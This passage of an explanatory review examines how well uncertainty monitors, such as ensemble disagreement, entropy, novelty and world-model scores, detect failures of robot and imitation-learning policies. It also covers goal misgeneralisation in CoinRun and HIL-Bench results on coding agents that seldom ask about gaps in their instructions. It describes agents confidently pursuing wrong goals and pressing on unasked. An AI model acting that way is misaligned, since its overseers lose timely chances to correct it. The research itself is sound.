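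On average, the networks classified 93.9 per cent of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, which confirms that they used the background. In another task, networks learned to recognise grey hair from portraits in which most grey-haired people were men, and they classified 86.5 per cent of bald men as grey-haired.

In the bird task, examining the network's internal representations helped much more with images that did not contain the shortcut. One method measures how far an image's representation lies from the average for each training class. At r = 0.7, it reduced the misses on unrelated images from 37 per cent to under 1 per cent, but the misses on birdless scenes, which contained the shortcut, only fell from 74 to 69 per cent. It did better in a task with coloured digits, where it reduced the misses on images that contained the shortcut from 30 to 15 per cent.

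Ming and colleagues tested single networks, so these figures are not miss rates for an ensemble. An ensemble would miss the same scenes if all its members relied on the background, which is likely if the background is much simpler to learn than the bird.

### When a shortcut sets off the alarm

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found that shortcuts can instead make ensemble members disagree almost completely. They grouped the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and trained ensembles of three networks. In one dataset they coloured each image according to its class, and in another they added a single coloured pixel. They tested the ensembles on unmodified images of the digit 0, which belonged to none of the classes.

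When the full-image colours predicted the class reliably enough in training, the members gave different answers to most test images, each with almost complete confidence. Without a shortcut, disagreement varied widely from image to image, and the members disagreed completely on few images. The single pixel had a similar but weaker effect until it predicted the class perfectly, at which point the members began to agree again. Wimmer and colleagues describe this as a sort of model collapse.

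These results probably overstate how well a gate would work, because they cover only the 20 per cent of predictions with the lowest confidence. Still, they show that a shortcut doesn't always prevent an alarm. They may differ from the results of the bird experiments because the empty lake had a background that the network had seen many times, while the zeros lacked the colour that the ensemble members had learned to use.

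A hypothetical car shows why this matters. Its input includes the brightness c of an indicator lamp, which in the recordings is 0 when the expert drives straight on and 1 when the expert steers 0.2. The three members of an ensemble have learned to steer

0.2c + bc(1 − c)

with b equal to −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The second term vanishes at c = 0 and c = 1, so all three fit the recordings perfectly. Now suppose that the car has to turn, so the expert would steer 0.2, and that the gate opens when the variance exceeds 0.01.

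| Lamp | Members' steering | Variance | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (c = 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Stays closed |
| Half as bright as usual (c = 0.5) | 0.075, 0.10, 0.125 | 0.0004 | Stays closed |
| Twice as bright as usual (c = 2) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.027 | Opens |

When the lamp is off, the members drive straight on and the gate stays closed, because "off" is a familiar value. When the lamp is twice as bright as usual, each member extrapolates differently and the gate opens. A dim lamp is also new, but its brightness is so close to the recorded values that the members still nearly agree. Something similar might explain the agreement under the perfect pixel shortcut, since removing one pixel changes an image much less than removing all its colour. Wimmer and colleagues did not test this.

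An ensemble tends to make a confident error when all its members use the same shortcut and the shortcut's current value is familiar from the training data. It tends to trigger a takeover request when that value is unlike anything in the training data, or when the members use different cues that point to different actions. Common shortcuts in imitation learning, such as an unlit brake light or a speed of zero, mostly have familiar values.

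### Shared data, architecture, encoders and size

Members that learn from the same data disagree less, even if they are no more accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a harder image collection with 100 classes. Networks trained on separate sets had an error rate of 67.9 per cent and a disagreement rate of 69.5 per cent. Networks trained on a common set from different starting weights had almost the same error rate, 68.1 per cent, but their disagreement rate was only 59.5 per cent. Robot learners often have only a few dozen demonstrations, so splitting them among the members would leave each with very little to learn from.

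Using different architectures may not stop an ensemble's members from making the same errors if one cue is much simpler than the rest. Shah and colleagues joined pictures of the digits 0 and 1 to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image was enough to identify the class. Four different image networks all used only the digit. Shuffling the digits across images reduced their accuracy to chance, but shuffling the vehicles did not change their classifications. One of these networks classified the vehicles with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

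Many robot policies use a pretrained encoder, a network that converts camera images into a shorter list of features. If all members of an ensemble share a frozen encoder, none of them can use a feature it discards, as Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Agree to Disagree*. For example, if the encoder discards the colour of traffic lights, the members could not disagree about a light turning green.

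The evidence on pretraining is mixed, however. In the experiment with different picture styles, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement often matched error better when both networks started from the same pretrained weights. For networks trained on cartoons and tested on art, error was 25.6 per cent and disagreement was 25.3 per cent with pretraining, compared with 69.1 and 41.9 per cent without it. But training could still adjust most of the pretrained weights, so this result is only weak evidence about a shared encoder that stays frozen.

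Larger networks also tend to disagree less with one another. The fall in measured epistemic uncertainty as models grow is called uncertainty collapse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 networks and found that more powerful networks often gave much less diverse predictions. They cite evidence that extra parameters reduce the variation between training runs.

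Suppose that small networks' outputs have a variance of 0.04, and that a large network behaves like the average of 25 independent small ones. The variance between large networks is then 0.04/25 = 0.0016. A gate with a threshold of 0.01 would request a takeover with the small networks but not with the large ones. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the small networks share, so the large networks would still make it.

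Networks may disagree less because they are more accurate and make fewer errors. This becomes a problem for a gate when disagreement falls faster than error. Abe and colleagues measured how well the ensembles predicted, not which errors went unnoticed, so their results do not show whether disagreement fell faster than error.

### A driving ensemble that stayed below its threshold

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the conditions of a gated learner. It applies DRIL, Brantley and colleagues' method, which penalises disagreement instead of requesting a takeover, to a racing game in which the policy receives overhead images of the car and track. In this version, a learner separate from the ensemble received a reward of +1 when the ensemble's disagreement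 score was below a threshold and −1 when it was above.

The ensemble had five policies, each trained on its own random resample of the demonstrations. The threshold was the 98th percentile of scores on the expert's data. One version of the learner drew its actions from a Gaussian distribution, which can produce values outside the valid range, and the other drew them from a Beta distribution, which cannot.

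With the Beta learner, the score often stayed below the threshold even when the car was driving badly or had left the track. A gate with the same score and threshold would have stayed closed in those moments.

The members may not have agreed as closely as this suggests, because the score also depends on the size of the learner's action. If steering is the only action, the score equals the variance of the members' steering multiplied by the square of the learner's steering value. With a variance of 0.04, the score is 0.04 when the learner steers fully to one side but only 0.0004 when it steers 0.1. A car that runs off a bend because it hardly steers would therefore have a low score even if the members disagreed strongly. EnsembleDAgger avoids this problem by using the variance directly.

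Petrazzini and Antonelo argue that the nearly constant reward explains why the Beta learner got worse during training. With 20 demonstrations from an expert that also used a Beta distribution, its average game score fell from 794 before the DRIL phase to 267 at the end. But the Gaussian learner also declined late in training, from a peak of 802 to 218 in its best setting, although its disagreement score sometimes crossed the threshold. The nearly constant reward is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study has only one training run per setting and does not count how many bad steps stayed below the threshold.

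### Training the members to disagree

If ordinary training gives every member the same shortcut, an engineer can try to force the members apart. D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini and colleagues propose, trains one network normally and then trains another to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the penalty for agreement on an unlabelled input is

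−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same class. If both give it 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the penalty is only 0.20.

For the car with the brake light, the unlabelled inputs could be frames in which a pedestrian is present and the light is off. A first network that relies on the light drives on. The second network has to disagree with it on these frames while still fitting the recordings, so it must find a different cue, such as the pedestrian. The two would then disagree when a pedestrian steps out, which would trigger a takeover request. De Haan and colleagues obtained a similar disagreement by hiding inputs from some policies, but their method needs a list of candidate causes and D-BAT doesn't.

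D-BAT depends heavily on its unlabelled inputs, which need to combine the cues in ways that the training data do not. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this on digits joined to pictures of cars and trucks, with the digits randomised at test time so that only the vehicles were informative. Ordinary training gave 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. The better of the two D-BAT networks reached 73.3 per cent with unlabelled images of the same kind as the test images, but only 58.0 per cent when frogs, cats and other objects replaced the vehicles in the unlabelled images.

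The unlabelled inputs can also introduce a new shortcut. If they come from a different camera, for instance, the second network could keep relying on the brake light and reverse its answer whenever it detects that camera. It would satisfy the training objective without learning anything about pedestrians. D-BAT could also produce needless requests, because the penalty applies to every unlabelled frame, including those the first network gets right.

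In one test, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five classes as unlabelled data. D-BAT was slightly less accurate than ordinary training, at 91.2 per cent compared with 92 per cent. When the test images came from CIFAR-100, the ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7.

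Other ways of forcing diversity can do more harm. Abe and colleagues tested nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging diverse predictions improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct, so making the members disagree mainly worsens good predictions. Their methods encouraged diversity on the training data. D-BAT trains members to agree there and disagree elsewhere, which may explain why it does less harm.

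Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, counted how many ensemble members give up a shortcut. They trained ensembles of 100 networks on images in which several features predicted the label equally well. Without forced diversity, all 100 networks used the same feature in each of three datasets. They then tried five ways of rewarding networks for disagreeing on real images with new combinations of features. For each dataset, the table shows the method that got the most networks to give up the shortcut. The last column gives the probability that five networks picked at random from the 100 would all use the shortcut.

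| Dataset | Shortcut | Networks still using it | Average accuracy before and after | All of five use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 84% | 100% → 73% | 41% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 62% | 92% → 85% | 9% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 86% | 86% → 72% | 46% |

A gate can trigger when only a minority of the members abandon the shortcut. If 14 of 100 networks answer 1 and the rest answer 0, the variance is 0.12, about half the maximum of 0.25. But running a hundred networks on a robot would take a lot of compute, and an ensemble of five drawn from the CelebA networks would agree unanimously almost half the time.

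## How many robot failures uncertainty signals miss

Several research groups have recorded autonomous robots succeeding and failing, then counted how many of the failures set off an alarm. The detection rate is the share of failures that did, and the rest are misses. The monitors in these studies work like a gated learner's rules for requesting a takeover, except that they don't hand over control.

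### Erratic and consistent failures

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for diffusion policies, and divides the policies' failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, for example by alternating between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until the robot hits it. In a consistent failure, also called a task progression failure, the policy sticks to a plan that does not accomplish the task, such as setting an object down in the wrong place. Consistent failures are the closest counterpart to a series of confident errors. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses the same division.

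Sentinel detects erratic failures with a consistency score. The policy plans h actions ahead, carries out the first k of them and then makes a new plan, so two successive plans overlap for h − k steps. With the usual settings of h = 16 and k = 8, they overlap for eight steps. Since a diffusion policy generates plans at random, Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old and new distributions over the overlapping steps. After j rounds of replanning, the score is

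η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

and Sentinel raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold.

Like ensemble disagreement, this score is computed without the expert's action. Suppose a policy plans to steer 0.30 at every update, while the expert would steer −0.20. Each D is close to zero, so η hardly grows. If the policy instead switches between planning 0.30 and −0.20, every switch adds to η, even though half of the plans are right.

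The results fit this reasoning. When two simulated robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, most failures were erratic, and the score detected 99 per cent of them. In tests that mainly produced consistent failures, it detected only 44 per cent. In one of these tests, the robots had to cover an object placed outside the range of positions in the demonstrations, and they visibly put the cover in the wrong place. The best version of the score detected 12 per cent of the failures in this task, and the variance of the policy's sampled actions detected none.

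To detect consistent failures, Sentinel also gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time remaining. The model then classifies the run as failing or not. Adding this model raised the detection rate on consistent failures from 44 to 93 per cent and the false alarm rate by 7 per cent. It helped because it had information about the task and the robot's progress that the policy's outputs lacked.

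The 93 per cent depended on choosing the right model for each task. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for the box and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cover, where GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95 per cent of successful runs. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would judge progress. A more lasting limitation is that the alarm tends to come late, as with Reward-DAgger's progress estimate. In the test with unfamiliar boxes, GPT-4o raised its alarms after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 15 for the consistency score. Agia and colleagues argue that consistent failures are less urgent, which is reasonable for a misplaced cover but not for a car that confidently turns the wrong way.

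### A surgical robot with twenty kinds of failure

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) counts the misses for each of 20 kinds of failure. The researchers trained policies for four tasks on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were done in simulation. The other two, pulling tissue back and inserting a shunt (a small tube), were done on the real robot with artificial tissue. The test set contained 80 successful runs and 320 failed runs, with 20 for each kind of failure in simulation and 10 for each kind on the real robot.

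For each task, a score's threshold was the highest value it reached in another 19 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 (5 per cent) chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. This method does not limit missed failures, because it uses no data from failed runs. Agia and colleagues, who set their threshold in a similar way, note that a guarantee about detection would require data from failures too.

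The ensemble score used three separately trained policies and tracked changes in how far apart their planned positions were. It detected 103 of the 320 failures, or 32.2 per cent, and raised false alarms in 2 of the 80 successful runs, or 2.5 per cent. Choosing thresholds in hindsight to allow 5 per cent false alarms on each task increased detection only to 34.4 per cent, so a poor choice of threshold does not explain the low rate.

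The detection rate varied greatly by type of failure. The table compares the ensemble with the study's best monitor, a model of expected visual change that used the robot's wrist camera.

| Task and failure | Origin | Ensemble disagreement | Expected visual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle: dropped | Natural | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle: insecure grasp | Natural | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Needle: slips in the gripper | Induced | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
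| Needle: blood obscures the view | Induced | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ring: dropped | Induced | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Ring: misaligned with the post | Natural | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Tissue: a stray needle appears | Induced | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shunt: misaligned | Natural | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Shunt: camera freezes | Induced | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Across all 20 kinds, the visual model detected 306 failures, or 95.6 per cent, with the same false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent. When Huang and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points, it averaged a detection rate of 93.4 per cent and a false alarm rate of 4.7 per cent.

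### Why policy outputs can stay undisturbed

The ensemble score compares the actions three policies propose for the same input. A failure can affect the score only by changing the input in a way that makes the policies disagree. When a needle falls, the gripper is empty, and some policies may propose going back for the needle while others propose carrying on. This would explain the high detection rate.

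When a needle slips, it is still between the gripper's jaws, so the image looks much like an ordinary step in carrying a needle, and all three policies can continue the same movement. Blood on the lens changes the image far more, but every policy receives the same blurred image, and in these runs their plans evidently did not start to diverge. The previous section explains why networks trained on the same demonstrations tend to respond alike.

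A frozen camera repeats the same image, so the policies' outputs and the gap between them change very little. Because this score responds to changes in disagreement, it can stay low even if the policies disagree strongly throughout. A gate that used the variance itself might do better in that case.

The visual model works differently. It receives four recent camera views and the next four commands, and it has learned from successful demonstrations what the camera should show after those commands. It does this by flow matching, which turns random noise step by step into a plausible view. To score a real view, Huang and colleagues run the process backwards and find the noise ε from which the model would have generated it. The score is the squared length of that noise:

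r = ‖ε‖²

A view the model would often generate maps back to ordinary noise, while an unexpected view maps back to noise far from the centre of the distribution, which makes r large. The compressed view consists of 2,048 numbers, so r would average 2,048 in normal operation if the model were perfect.

The visual model detected 9 of 10 camera freezes when it had the robot's commands as an input, but a version without them detected only 2. An unchanging image is suspicious only if the robot has been told to move. Huang and colleagues point out that simple sensor faults may not need a learned monitor. A few lines of code could check whether successive frames are identical.

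Other scores from the same test runs help distinguish between possible explanations for the ensemble's misses. All the visual scores in this table use the wrist camera.

| Score | What it compares | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Plans of three policies for one input | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Action entropy | Plans sampled from one policy for one input | 29.4% | 0% |
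| Novelty | The current input and those in the demonstrations | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Forecast uncertainty | Several forecasts from the visual model | 4.1% | 0% |
| Expected visual change | The actual view and the views the model expects | 95.6% | 2.5% |

The last two rows come from the same visual model. Huang and colleagues detected 4.1 per cent of the failures by measuring how much its forecasts varied, and 95.6 per cent by comparing its forecasts with what the camera then showed. Evidently the forecasts often varied little but were wrong, as can also happen with an ensemble's predictions of a steering angle. The next camera image exposes a wrong forecast within a fraction of a second, but the learner receives the expert's steering angle only if it requests it.

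This check can raise an alarm only after something has visibly gone wrong, on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. It also depends on the camera's position. With a fixed camera further away, the visual model detected only 46.2 per cent of the failures, fewer than half as many as with the wrist camera.

### Which failures were the policy's own errors

Huang and colleagues induced 230 of the 320 failures by forcing the gripper open, pushing the needle, restraining the tissue, altering the commands on their way to the motors or tampering with the camera images. The other 90 occurred naturally and fall into five of the 20 kinds of failure. Adding up the counts for each kind shows that the ensemble detected 53 per cent of the natural failures (48 of 90) and 24 per cent of the induced ones (55 of 230). The overall rate of 32.2 per cent therefore depends heavily on which faults the experimenters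 chose to include.

The ensemble detected 47 of the 60 natural failures in which the robot dropped the needle or grasped something insecurely, but only 1 of the 30 in which it misaligned the ring or the shunt. Misalignments look most like confident errors, because the robot moves steadily to the wrong place without any outside interference. They were also the hardest failures for the visual model to detect, and it caught 21 of the 30. If a policy commands a movement to the wrong place and the robot carries it out, each camera view follows from the last as the model predicts.

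Like other tests that score whole runs, this one does not count wrong actions, and in some induced failures the policy's commands may have been right until the experimenters changed them. No expert supplied the correct action at each step, so we can't tell how many of the missed failures contained confident errors, or how many such errors occurred in successful runs. No expert was waiting to take over either, so the test does not show whether an alarm a second after a needle begins to slip would leave enough time to save it.

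The counting rule may also understate how well the ensemble would work as a gate. Huang and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the score is above its threshold at some point after the failure begins. If the ensemble's disagreement peaked just before the needle fell and then subsided, the run would count as a miss, even though an early takeover request is the most useful kind.

A supervisor needs to know how often a run fails when no alarm has sounded. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, in the same mixture as in this study. The ensemble would detect 32 of the failures and miss 68, and about 878 of the 900 successful runs would pass without an alarm. Of the 946 runs without an alarm, 68 would fail, or 7.2 per cent. Without any monitor, the figure would be 10 per cent, so the absence of an alarm from the ensemble would be only weak evidence that a run had succeeded. With the visual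 model and the wrist camera, about 0.5 per cent of the runs without an alarm would fail.

### Higher detection rates in other studies

Uncertainty signals have done much better in other tests. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor called FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. FIPER raises an alarm only when the robot's recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are also widely scattered, as measured by their entropy. It detected 91 per cent of the failures.

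Entropy addresses the old problem of an obstacle that the robot can pass on either side. Suppose a policy samples ten actions, five at −1 and five at +1. Their variance is 1. If the ten actions are instead spread evenly from −0.9 to 0.9, their variance is only 0.33, although the policy now has no clear plan. Entropy, by contrast, is higher for the scattered actions. It is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if each action falls into a separate bin, compared with 1 bit for the two clear routes. Using entropy should therefore reduce needless takeover requests where the demonstrations contain several good options. It does not help with confident errors, because ten samples of the same wrong action have zero entropy.

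FIPER's 91 per cent came with many false alarms. It raised them in 35 per cent of successful runs, each of which would have interrupted an expert unnecessarily. With a constant threshold, like the one in the surgical study, FIPER raised false alarms in 13 per cent of successful runs and detected 59 per cent of failures. For both FIPER and its competitors, Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and time window length based on how well they worked across the test tasks, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

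Their results support the idea that many failures come with visible uncertainty, since a monitor that requires high entropy detected 91 per cent of them. But the difference between failed and successful runs was generally smaller for scores that use the policy's actions than for scores that use its observations. They conclude that failures are harder to detect from a policy's actions than from its observations.

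FIPER did far worse when another group tried it on a different robot and policy. Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026), in *RAFAIL*, recorded 135 failed and 43 successful runs of a real arm that picked up objects, stood a cup upright and poured a ball into a bowl. FIPER detected between 4.4 and 10.4 per cent of the failures, depending on how they condensed the policy's observations into a single list of numbers. Action entropy alone detected 46.7 per cent, with false alarms in 16.3 per cent of successful runs. FIPER seems to have lost most of its detections because it requires both signals to be high. This may be partly because the policy had no compact summary of its observations for the novelty detector to use.

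Schneider and colleagues' own monitor tracks the relationships between pairs of objects, such as the gripper and the cup, and filters out pairs that don't matter at the current stage of the task. It detected 58.5 per cent of the failures with 11.6 per cent false alarms. Without this filter, it detected 85.9 per cent of the failures but also raised an alarm in 69.8 per cent of the successful runs.

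### Disagreement in generalist policies

The latest studies concern generalist policies, large pretrained models that follow written instructions for many tasks. Many of them generate actions by flow matching, as Huang and colleagues' visual model generates views. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which to move the noise towards an action. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a policy and measure how much their velocities differ as they generate an action.

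Averaged over two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks, this measure of disagreement reached a balanced accuracy of 72 per cent, 8 percentage points above the best competing method, a novelty detector. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. That share was 81 per cent, so the detection rate must have been about 2 × 72 − 81 = 63 per cent. The same calculation gives about 70 per cent for the novelty detector. Disagreement therefore missed slightly more failures than the novelty detector did, but it raised false alarms on only 19 per cent of successes, compared with 42 per cent.

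More copies improved the results. On the real robot, balanced accuracy rose from 73 per cent with two copies to 78 per cent with four, but computing each action with four copies took about two and a half times as long as with the policy alone. The copies all start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same data in different orders, so adding more may not reveal a mistake that comes from pretraining.

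*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training extra copies of the policy. It makes small random changes to some of the policy's weights and compares the original's actions with those of four altered versions. If the training data tightly constrain the right action, these changes should make little difference. Lee and Har tested the method on 6,000 simulated runs in which they had moved the objects, altered their appearance or changed the surroundings.

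Their evidence includes a failure that a consistency score would probably miss. The policy picked up a bowl correctly, then put it where the plate had been during training instead of at the plate's new position. The perturbation score crossed its threshold before the failure, and its balanced accuracy over all 500 runs with that kind of change was 90 per cent. A policy can therefore be consistent over time and still be sensitive to small changes in its weights, so uncertainty signals can detect some consistent failures.

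The same method did only a little better than guessing on another set of moved objects, where 79 per cent of the runs failed. Its balanced accuracy was 61 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Lee and Har also report the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. This was 0.64 for their method and 0.43 for action entropy, so by the entropy measure the policy tended to look more certain when failing than when succeeding. The perturbation method had the best average balanced accuracy over all 12 sets of changes, at 76 per cent. On a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and then faced a black one, a novelty detector did better, with 91 per cent against 83 for the perturbation method.

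The random changes also have to be the right size for the policy. In a preliminary test on the real robot, the probability of ranking a failed run above a successful one was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1, 0.66 at 0.2, and 0.40 at 0.3, which is worse than chance. Choosing the strength required examples of failed runs, although the method needs none to set its threshold.

Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, compared ensembles of separately trained policies with several methods that estimate uncertainty from a single policy. On three simulated tasks from the robomimic benchmark, ensembles of just two policies gave the best results. On nine tasks from a larger benchmark, LIBERO-90, the researchers' own single-policy method was the most accurate, at 79.4 per cent. Ensembles can therefore provide one of the best available signals, even though a similar signal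 missed two thirds of the failures on the surgical robot.

They also found that one earlier single-policy method, BayesDiff, can report low uncertainty for purely numerical reasons. Flow matching moves from noise to an action in T steps of size 1/T. If the network's weights are slightly wrong, they are wrong in the same way at every step, so the small errors add up. BayesDiff in effect treats the errors as independent from step to step, so they largely cancel in its uncertainty estimate.

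In a simplified example, suppose that uncertainty about the weights gives the velocity a variance of 0.04 at every step. If the same error persists throughout, the final action also has a variance of 0.04. If the errors are independent, its variance is

T × 0.04/T² = 0.04/T

which is 0.004 for 10 steps and 0.0004 for 100. With a threshold of 0.01, a gate would open for the true variance but stay closed for both of the reported ones. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that BayesDiff's reported variance is at most a constant divided by T, so an engineer who makes the calculation of actions more precise also drives the warning signal towards zero. Setting a new threshold for each T would correct the overall scale, but the number of steps also changed which situations BayesDiff ranked as most uncertain.

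Another of their tests varied only the wording of the robot's instructions, from specific to vague. Vaguer instructions should make a policy less certain about what to do, but every method's uncertainty score stayed nearly constant when they calculated it from the policy's last layer alone. The network may have discarded the differences in wording by then. They then included the policy's earlier internal summary of the images and the instruction in the calculation, without changing the policy or its actions, and the score rose with vagueness for all but one method.

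## Whether other trained agents ask for help when they are wrong

An agent's internal features can lack the information that should prompt a request, as in the test with vaguer instructions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs of this in an agent that can ask for help while it plays a video game. Their agent learned by trial and error with a reward (reinforcement learning) rather than by copying an expert, so the study can't show how often imitators go wrong. It does show how request rules like those imitators use behave when a trained agent competently does the wrong thing.

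### A coin in an unexpected place

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level with ledges and monsters. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, and nothing if it hits a monster or runs out of time. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so heading right worked as well as looking for the coin. In the test levels the coin was in a random place, and the agent jumped over it and kept running towards the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent skilfully pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. As with causal confusion, the agent could not have told the misleading cue from the true one using the training data alone.

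A second agent, trained on the test levels, played the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the action for that one step. Trinh and colleagues tried five request signals, all computed from the scores or probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. With one signal, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. With another, it asked when the entropy of the probabilities was high. They set the thresholds using the training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked when it was less certain than it had been in 80 per cent of its training steps.

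With that threshold, the agent also asked for help at about 20 per cent of steps in the test levels, and thresholds set at the other percentiles carried over almost as closely. Moving the coin therefore barely changed the agent's overall certainty. If the test levels had confused the agent, it would have asked much more often.

The five signals worked about equally well, and the agent earned more reward with each of them than it did alone. But it rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, after it had already made its mistake.

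Across 1,000 test levels, an agent that asked for help at random times did significantly better than one that asked the same number of times but used its action probabilities to decide when. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because random requests also fall in the early and middle parts of a level, where the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. The size of the advantage may depend on the expert acting for only one step. If the expert kept control until the two agents agreed, as in LazyDAgger, a single request near the coin might be enough, and even a request at the wall might let the expert go back for the coin.

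They also tried a novelty detector, which encloses the training observations in the smallest sphere that fits them and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It was barely better than the action probabilities when given raw game images, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. When given the agent's internal features, it did about as well as random requests. Its requests were spread over the whole level and had no visible connection with the coin, so it may have succeeded for the same reason random requests did.

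### Two helpers, one of which couldn't find the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers that decide at each step whether the agent or the expert acts, to find out how much better a request rule could be. Both learned on the test levels, which a real gate could not do. One received the raw game image, and the other received features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network.

| Helper's input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
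|---|---|---|
| Raw game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the raw image asked for help only when there was a coin, while the helper given the internal features asked more than twice as often when there was none. The second helper had learned to ask near ledges, where the expert could choose the best jump. Because many of the coins lay on ledges, this worked well without the helper recognizing the coin. Both helpers far outperformed all the other methods, including random requests.

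Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This is plausible, because the agent's reward in training never depended on recognising it. But the evidence is indirect, since a helper can also fail to use information in its input. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would test the conclusion more directly.

If the diagnosis is right, it limits every request rule that uses those features. Let x be the game image, φ(x) the features, and s any score computed from them. Take two images that differ only in that the second has a coin on the ledge ahead. If the features omit the coin, then

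φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), and so s(φ(x₁)) = s(φ(x₂))

This holds whether s is an entropy, a distance from the training data, the disagreement among several policies built on the same features, or a classifier trained on the expert's corrections. A lower threshold opens the gate for both images or for neither. More labels don't help unless retraining changes the features. Pagliardini and colleagues made a similar point about ensembles that share a frozen encoder.

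Such a score can still do better than chance if the features include something correlated with the missing fact. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, the agent is about to miss a coin at 100 of them, and the expert will accept 50 requests. A score unrelated to the coin would catch about 5 of those 100 steps. If 200 steps are near ledges, including 60 of the 100, a gate that makes all its requests near ledges would catch about 15. A gate that detected the coin could catch 50. The ledge rule also fails once the coins are somewhere else.

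But having the relevant fact in the input is not enough. The novelty detector received the same raw images as the successful helper and gained almost nothing from them, because only the helper had learned from rewards in the test levels that the coin mattered.

### Coding agents with gaps in their instructions

Language-model agents work through a task step by step, using tools such as a file editor or a database, and they can ask for help in plain words. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether they ask at the right time. (Tu Trinh is the first author of both this paper and the CoinRun study.) The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The researchers took tasks that leading models could usually solve and put three to five gaps in each. A request might call for a count of "quick pit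 stops" without defining "quick", use a phrase with several possible meanings, or contradict itself.

The agent can call a tool that stands in for a human colleague. If the agent asks about one of the gaps, the tool supplies the missing information. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question". An agent must fill every gap to pass a task, and the researchers kept a task only if models without the tool passed it at most 5 per cent of the time.

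Four leading models of early 2026 passed between 75 and 89 per cent of the tasks when given all the information in advance. When they had to decide whether to ask, they passed between 4 and 24 per cent. A pass means at least one correct solution in three attempts. Each arrow in the table points from the pass rate with full information to the rate when the model had to decide whether to ask.

| Model | Database tasks passed | Gaps asked about | Software tasks passed | Gaps asked about |
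|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 34.6% |

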